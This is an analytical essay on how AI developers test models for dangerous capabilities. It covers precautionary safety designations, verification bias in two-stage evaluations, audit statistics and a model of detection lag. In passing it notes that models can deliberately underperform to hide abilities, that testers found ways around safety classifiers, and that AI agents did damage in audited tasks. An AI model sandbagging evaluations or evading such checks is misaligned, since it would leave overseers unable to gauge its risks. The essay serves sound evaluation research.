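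OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An unnecessary halt could be far more disruptive than a few unnecessary refusals, so a Critical designation justifies much more confirmatory work than a High one.

Precaution can also make sense when nobody could get an answer in time. A laboratory trial may take many months and still be too small to detect a doubling of novices' success. In a public statement quoted by Fortune, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that the company could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's approach as a model for other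 developers.

Restricting a model early also gives the developer practice with its safeguards. Anthropic argued that launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. This is a good reason to start early, since the company expected its first version to have faults and testers had already found a few potentially effective ways around the classifiers. But it only supports restricting some model early, and it becomes weaker once the safeguards have been running for a year.

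### What unconfirmed designations cost

Unnecessary restrictions also affect legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers will sometimes block harmless questions. (It calls these false positives, but they are errors about questions, not about models.) Losing those answers brings users protection if the model is dangerous, but no benefit if it is harmless. In the example of 100 models, a developer that restricts every referral restricts almost six harmless models for every dangerous one.

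Anthropic reduces this burden by exempting vetted organisations from some of the blocking. To qualify, an organisation must have an established relationship with Anthropic and show that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past. A university laboratory might qualify fairly easily, but a student or a new company would find it harder.

Designations also become less informative. In the example, a model that both stages flag has a 75.6% chance of being dangerous, while one that the developer designates on the trigger alone has a 14.7% chance, but the public may see the same label on both. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the system card said only that OpenAI was treating it as High. One reader quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling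 on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had.

The label also no longer distinguishes between models if every new one gets it. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Readers could learn from this which safeguards the model had, but not whether it was more dangerous than the last one.

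A less visible consequence is that the developer does not find out how often its trigger is wrong. Suppose it restricts every referred model because it believes that 5% of all models are dangerous, when the true figure is 1%. The trigger would refer about 31 models in 100 instead of the expected 33, so the developer would probably not notice the error. But only 3.2% of the referred models would be dangerous, which is well inside the range where examining them is worthwhile. Restricting them all would result in a loss of 614, compared with 209 if the developer examined them first.

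The developer could discover this error by having specialists examine some of the models it has already restricted. In ten such examinations, the specialists would flag an average of 1.7 models if the base rate were 5% and 0.8 if it were 1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a company that releases a few major models a year would need many years of results, or would have to combine its results with those of other companies.

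The developer also has little immediate reason to do confirmatory testing, because once the safeguards are in place, no launch depends on the result. With the original losses, examining the 33 restricted models would slightly increase the total loss, because the specialists would wrongly clear 0.49 dangerous ones. This calculation leaves out what the developer would learn about its trigger, which could improve its decisions about every later model.

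### Criticism of developers' discretion

The main published criticism is that frameworks leave developers free to choose the default after seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. It found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for significant actions, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict a decision or check whether a company has kept its commitments.

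On governance, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group but 50% for the group's power to challenge management, noting that the leadership can decide without the group. They gave OpenAI 0% for internal audit. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully, as OpenAI arguably did with ChatGPT agent.

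*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, is harsher. It advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and says the Safety Advisory Group and the board are unlikely to object successfully. It notes that OpenAI promised independent third-party audits in the previous version of the framework, but in the new one promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it. The post calls the new wording weaker but more honest, arguing that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

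The same post argues that delaying a release until an assessment is finished is costly and usually unnecessary, but that a developer that will not wait should at least keep a safety buffer, a conservative allowance for what better elicitation would add to the results. If the model stays below the threshold with the buffer added, the developer could release it while the specialists work. This would make the third default much less risky, although the developer would have to estimate the buffer from tests that may understate the model's capabilities.

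Even when a developer designates a model as a precaution, outsiders have to take some of its protections on trust. OpenAI's High level requires security controls against theft of the model as well as safeguards against misuse. Users can see some of the misuse safeguards when a model refuses a question. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of that system's evaluations and safeguards, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to meet its own High security standard, and added that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

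Developers can reasonably defend some of this discretion. Stelling and colleagues accept that it may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain so uncertain, and requiring a Deep Dive after every high score could waste months on models that the company was going to restrict anyway. A written default for unclear cases preserves that discretion. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still judged the evidence, even though they worked for a company that wanted to launch the model. But if they were unsure, they had to apply the stronger safeguards, and they had to share their reasoning with the board before releasing the model. OpenAI's framework allows its group to reach the same cautious result but does not require it to.

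## Finding out what the first stage misses

A written default for unclear cases helps only with models that the trigger refers for the confirmatory test. If the trigger clears a dangerous model, the developer records it as a harmless model with a low score. This is **partial verification**, in which only referred models get the confirmatory test, so misses among cleared models go undetected.

Under partial verification, the trigger appears to have a sensitivity of 100% whatever its real sensitivity is. In the example of 100 models, the specialists flag an average of 5.84, all of them referred by the trigger. The apparent sensitivity would still be 100% if the trigger missed half the dangerous models, because the specialists would find fewer. Specificity calculated from the same results would be zero, because the trigger had flagged every model that the specialists found harmless.

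*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains why doctors have the same problem. A surgeon cannot take a biopsy if the scan shows nothing to cut out, and some confirmatory tests are too dangerous to give to people who are probably healthy. The main obstacle for AI developers is the cost of the specialists' time. Researchers can also overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

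### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a way to estimate the missing results, which works only if some of the cleared cases had the confirmatory test anyway. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer-screening programme for 500 people:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
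|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 400 |
| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Cancers per biopsy | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 66.7 | 50 |

Counting only people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The correction applies the rate found in each column to everyone in that column:

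corrected sensitivity = 66.7 / (66.7 + 50) = 57%

The same method raises the estimated specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan was specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of how it looked in the uncorrected figures.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as the rest. This holds if the choice of whom to biopsy depended only on recorded results. But if doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans because of lumps they had felt but not recorded, and none of the other 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be about 93%. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption with the available data, because the information that would contradict it is missing.

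An AI developer could easily break the assumption. If staff audit the cleared models that worry them most, the correction will overstate the number of misses. If they audit the models that are easiest to examine, such as small or old ones, the correction will probably understate that number. Staff can avoid both errors by choosing models at random, or by recording every reason for a choice so that a statistician can adjust for it.

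A more serious difficulty is that a good first test leaves few misses to find. Each cancer found in the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans represents ten in the whole group. If the doctors had found two cancers there instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a study of a cervical cancer test, in which 122 of 435 women had the confirmatory examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single miss would have reduced it to 70%.

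Common methods of calculating a margin of error don't solve this. The bootstrap, for example, measures how much an estimate varies across many new samples drawn from the original data. If the original data contain no misses, the new samples won't either, so the margin of error for the sensitivity will be zero.

### Why random audits find so little

In the example of 100 models, the trigger clears an average of 66.6, including 0.10 dangerous ones. If the developer audits a random tenth of the cleared models by examining them in full, it examines about 6.7 models in each round of 100, including 0.010 dangerous ones. The specialists recognise 90% of the dangerous models they examine, so the audit finds one that the trigger missed about once in 110 rounds. At six weeks a model, one team would take about 85 years, on average, to find one.

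The audit would also produce many false alarms. The specialists flag 5% of harmless models, so over those 110 rounds they would flag about 37 harmless models and the one dangerous one. A cleared model that they flagged would have less than a 3% chance of being above the threshold.

Clean audits would also be weak evidence that the trigger misses few dangerous models. Suppose the developer audits 67 cleared models over ten rounds with a perfect second stage and finds nothing. At 95% confidence, it can conclude only that less than about 4.4% of cleared models are dangerous. The trigger could still miss up to 2.9 dangerous models per round while catching 4.9, so its sensitivity could be as low as 63%. The developer would need about 2,000 clean audits to show that misses are as rare as in the example.

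*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) had a similar shortage of cases in its study of audits of AI agents. Out of 20 tasks, the smallest model did damage on seven, while the most capable ones did so on only one. A separate set of results from capable models contained too few damaging cases to reliably estimate how often audits miss damage. The study looked at harmful behaviour, not dangerous capability, but the statistical problem is the same.

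### Testing known dangerous models

Running the trigger on models already known to be dangerous is much more efficient, since every one of them is a chance to see a miss. If the trigger's true sensitivity is s, the probability that it catches all of n independent dangerous models is sⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least s, the developer needs enough models to bring sⁿ down to 5%:

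| Known dangerous models, all caught | Sensitivity shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 149 | 98% |

If the trigger misses one model, the number of models needed to show 98% sensitivity rises from 149 to 236. A trigger also needs a true sensitivity considerably above 98% to have much chance of passing. At 99.5%, it would catch all 149 models less than half the time.

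*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. An evaluator can write 299 prompts fairly quickly, but nobody has 149 dangerous models. If 5% of models were dangerous, a developer would have to examine about 3,000 in full to find 149, even if the specialists never made a mistake.

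A developer could create dangerous models for testing the trigger by giving harmless models extra training in a dangerous skill. But a model trained on laboratory problems would probably do well on a test of laboratory problems, which would make the trigger look more sensitive than it is. Variants of one model also share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a hundred of them might provide little more evidence than one independent case. It would still be useful to run old triggers on any model that specialists have confirmed as dangerous, such as GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, because even one clear miss would reveal a fault. A single success would be only weak evidence that the trigger works.

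### Choosing better cases to examine

The developer can find more of the missed dangerous models by auditing models just below the referral cut than by auditing at random. In the earlier example of 2,000 models, 1,530 solved fewer than 16 problems and were cleared, and 10 of these were dangerous. Nine of the 10 were among the 529 models that solved between 8 and 15 problems. A hundred audits in that group would therefore include 1.7 dangerous models on average, compared with 0.65 for a hundred audits chosen at random from all the cleared models.

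But such an audit cannot find a dangerous model with a very low score, which severe under-elicitation or deliberate underperformance would produce. The developer should therefore also give the confirmatory test to a few models chosen at random from the lowest scorers. Cronin and Vickers warn against estimating a test's accuracy at levels where nobody has had the confirmatory test. They cite a prostate cancer study whose corrected figures implied that no man under 60 with a very low blood-test result had cancer. Using data from another trial, in which doctors took biopsies regardless of the blood-test result, they estimate that well over 100 of the roughly 2,300 men in the low-scoring group had cancer.

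Retesting cleared models with newer prompts and tools can reveal misses caused by weak elicitation. It takes little effort because the first stage is automated, so the developer can retest every cleared model and send only the new high scorers to the specialists. In the example of 100 models, if better elicitation pushed half of the missed models and a tenth of the harmless ones over the cut, the specialists would again examine about 6.7 models per round, but they would find a miss about once in 22 rounds instead of once in 110. Retesting cannot reveal a miss if the questions measure the wrong skill.

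In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed. However, the framework applies to new or updated deployments, including old models with significant new features or newly released weights. It does not clearly require a new test when someone outside the company finds a better way to use an unchanged model.

A developer can also wait to see what users discover after release, when many more people have access to the model and face no launch deadline. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, doubt this will lead to quick corrections. They expect evaluators to be busy preparing for the next model and developers to favour tests that make their systems look safe, so estimates of danger may not change much until something goes wrong.

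Using discoveries after release to check the trigger also means judging cleared models by a weaker standard than referred ones. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures that had this problem. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, while those who passed got a telephone call a week or so later. But 181 of the patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used those results to correct the figures, the test no longer met the study's own target for ruling out fractures. A doctor may reasonably ignore a tiny fracture that heals by itself, but a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet still matters because someone may use it later.

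The remaining option is to give some models both stages regardless of the first result. Researchers have done this with stored blood samples in studies of Lyme disease and with the records of students who sat every station of an examination. The comparison is fair if the developer chooses the models before seeing their scores and hides the scores from the specialists. Flagship models are the best choice because a larger share of them is likely to be dangerous. If 30% were above the threshold, 33 full examinations would find about ten dangerous models. If the trigger caught all ten, that would be enough to show a sensitivity of at least 74%. That result would apply only to flagship models, and the trigger might do worse on small ones.

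A developer that already examines every flagship model in full, for example because its first-stage test is saturated, can check what the first stage misses without adding any full examinations. It only has to keep running the automated tests and record whether each model's results would have triggered a full examination.

### OpenAI's periodic deep dives

In its framework, OpenAI plans to supplement its automated tests with "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". These dives could reveal capabilities that the tests missed if some of them covered models that the tests had cleared.

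The framework's detailed rules do not require this. They leave Deep Dives to the Safety Advisory Group's discretion and set no schedule for the periodic ones and no method for choosing models. If the group requests Deep Dives only on models it already doubts, OpenAI will have partial verification again.

The published assessments of Astra do not fill this gap, because OpenAI was already worried about that model. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing for major releases, the capability evaluations and the reasons for the decision. It does not specifically promise to report how often Deep Dive results differed from those of the automated tests.

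Even a few deep dives on cleared models could be useful if OpenAI measured more than the final verdict. Suppose specialists take six models that the invented biology test cleared, repeat its 40 problems with their own best elicitation, and raise the scores by an average of 5 problems, with a standard deviation of 3. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 2 to 8 problems. Even if none of the six models were dangerous, the developer would learn that its scores are too low and that it should improve its elicitation or lower the cutoff. This would not measure the trigger's sensitivity, because dangerous models might gain more from expert help than harmless ones. But it would give early warning of weak elicitation, a common cause of misses, in months instead of decades.

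### How late a detection may come

The calculations so far treat a miss as permanent. In practice, developers keep releasing stronger models, and a later test may detect a capability that an earlier one missed. Bova and colleagues built a theoretical model to study how long that might take.

They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale and arrange the tests in order of severity. Each level of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher when the tests for that level are better. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe capability that any test has detected. The model allows no false alarms, so this estimate can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate has the same value r at every level above the capability threshold, then:

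chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is how far the AI system has gone past the threshold. With a rate of 2, evaluators have an 86% chance of detecting a system one level past the threshold. With a rate of 0.5, they have a 39% chance.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and systems that advance one level in each period. They compare strong tests with tests that have a quarter of the detection rate. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

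| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level: average lag | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Equally good at every level: never detected | Almost never | Just under 10% |
| Very poor above level 6: average lag | Just under 0.5 periods | 1.27 periods |
| Very poor above level 6: never detected | About 10% | 40% |

In the weak-test column, the average lag gets shorter when the tests for severe capabilities get worse. This happens because the average includes only the crossings that evaluators eventually detect, and the worse tests miss crossings that would otherwise have been detected late. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly it had found past problems could therefore mistake worse tests for better ones.

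Evaluators can also use the model to help decide how to divide a limited testing budget. If they test only near the level of current systems, they can follow gradual progress, but each underestimate affects where they aim the next tests, so errors build up. If they test only around a distant threshold, they will not see systems approaching it and may have no safeguards ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend spending on both in every period, though they do not give a ratio. They also warn that starting late is expensive, because evaluators then have to build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

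In the model, a capable system's results on different tests are independent, so a long series of tests will probably catch it eventually. This is optimistic because weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could lower the results of every test at once. If a system had a 20% chance of hiding its ability throughout, even the strong tests would miss it at least 20% of the time.

Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and do not estimate detection rates for any real set of tests. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, and concluded that the results were hard to translate into such rates. A developer can still use their model to compare testing plans under several assumed rates. To find the rate for its own tests, the developer would have to examine some of the AI models it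 has cleared, because partial verification leaves out that data.
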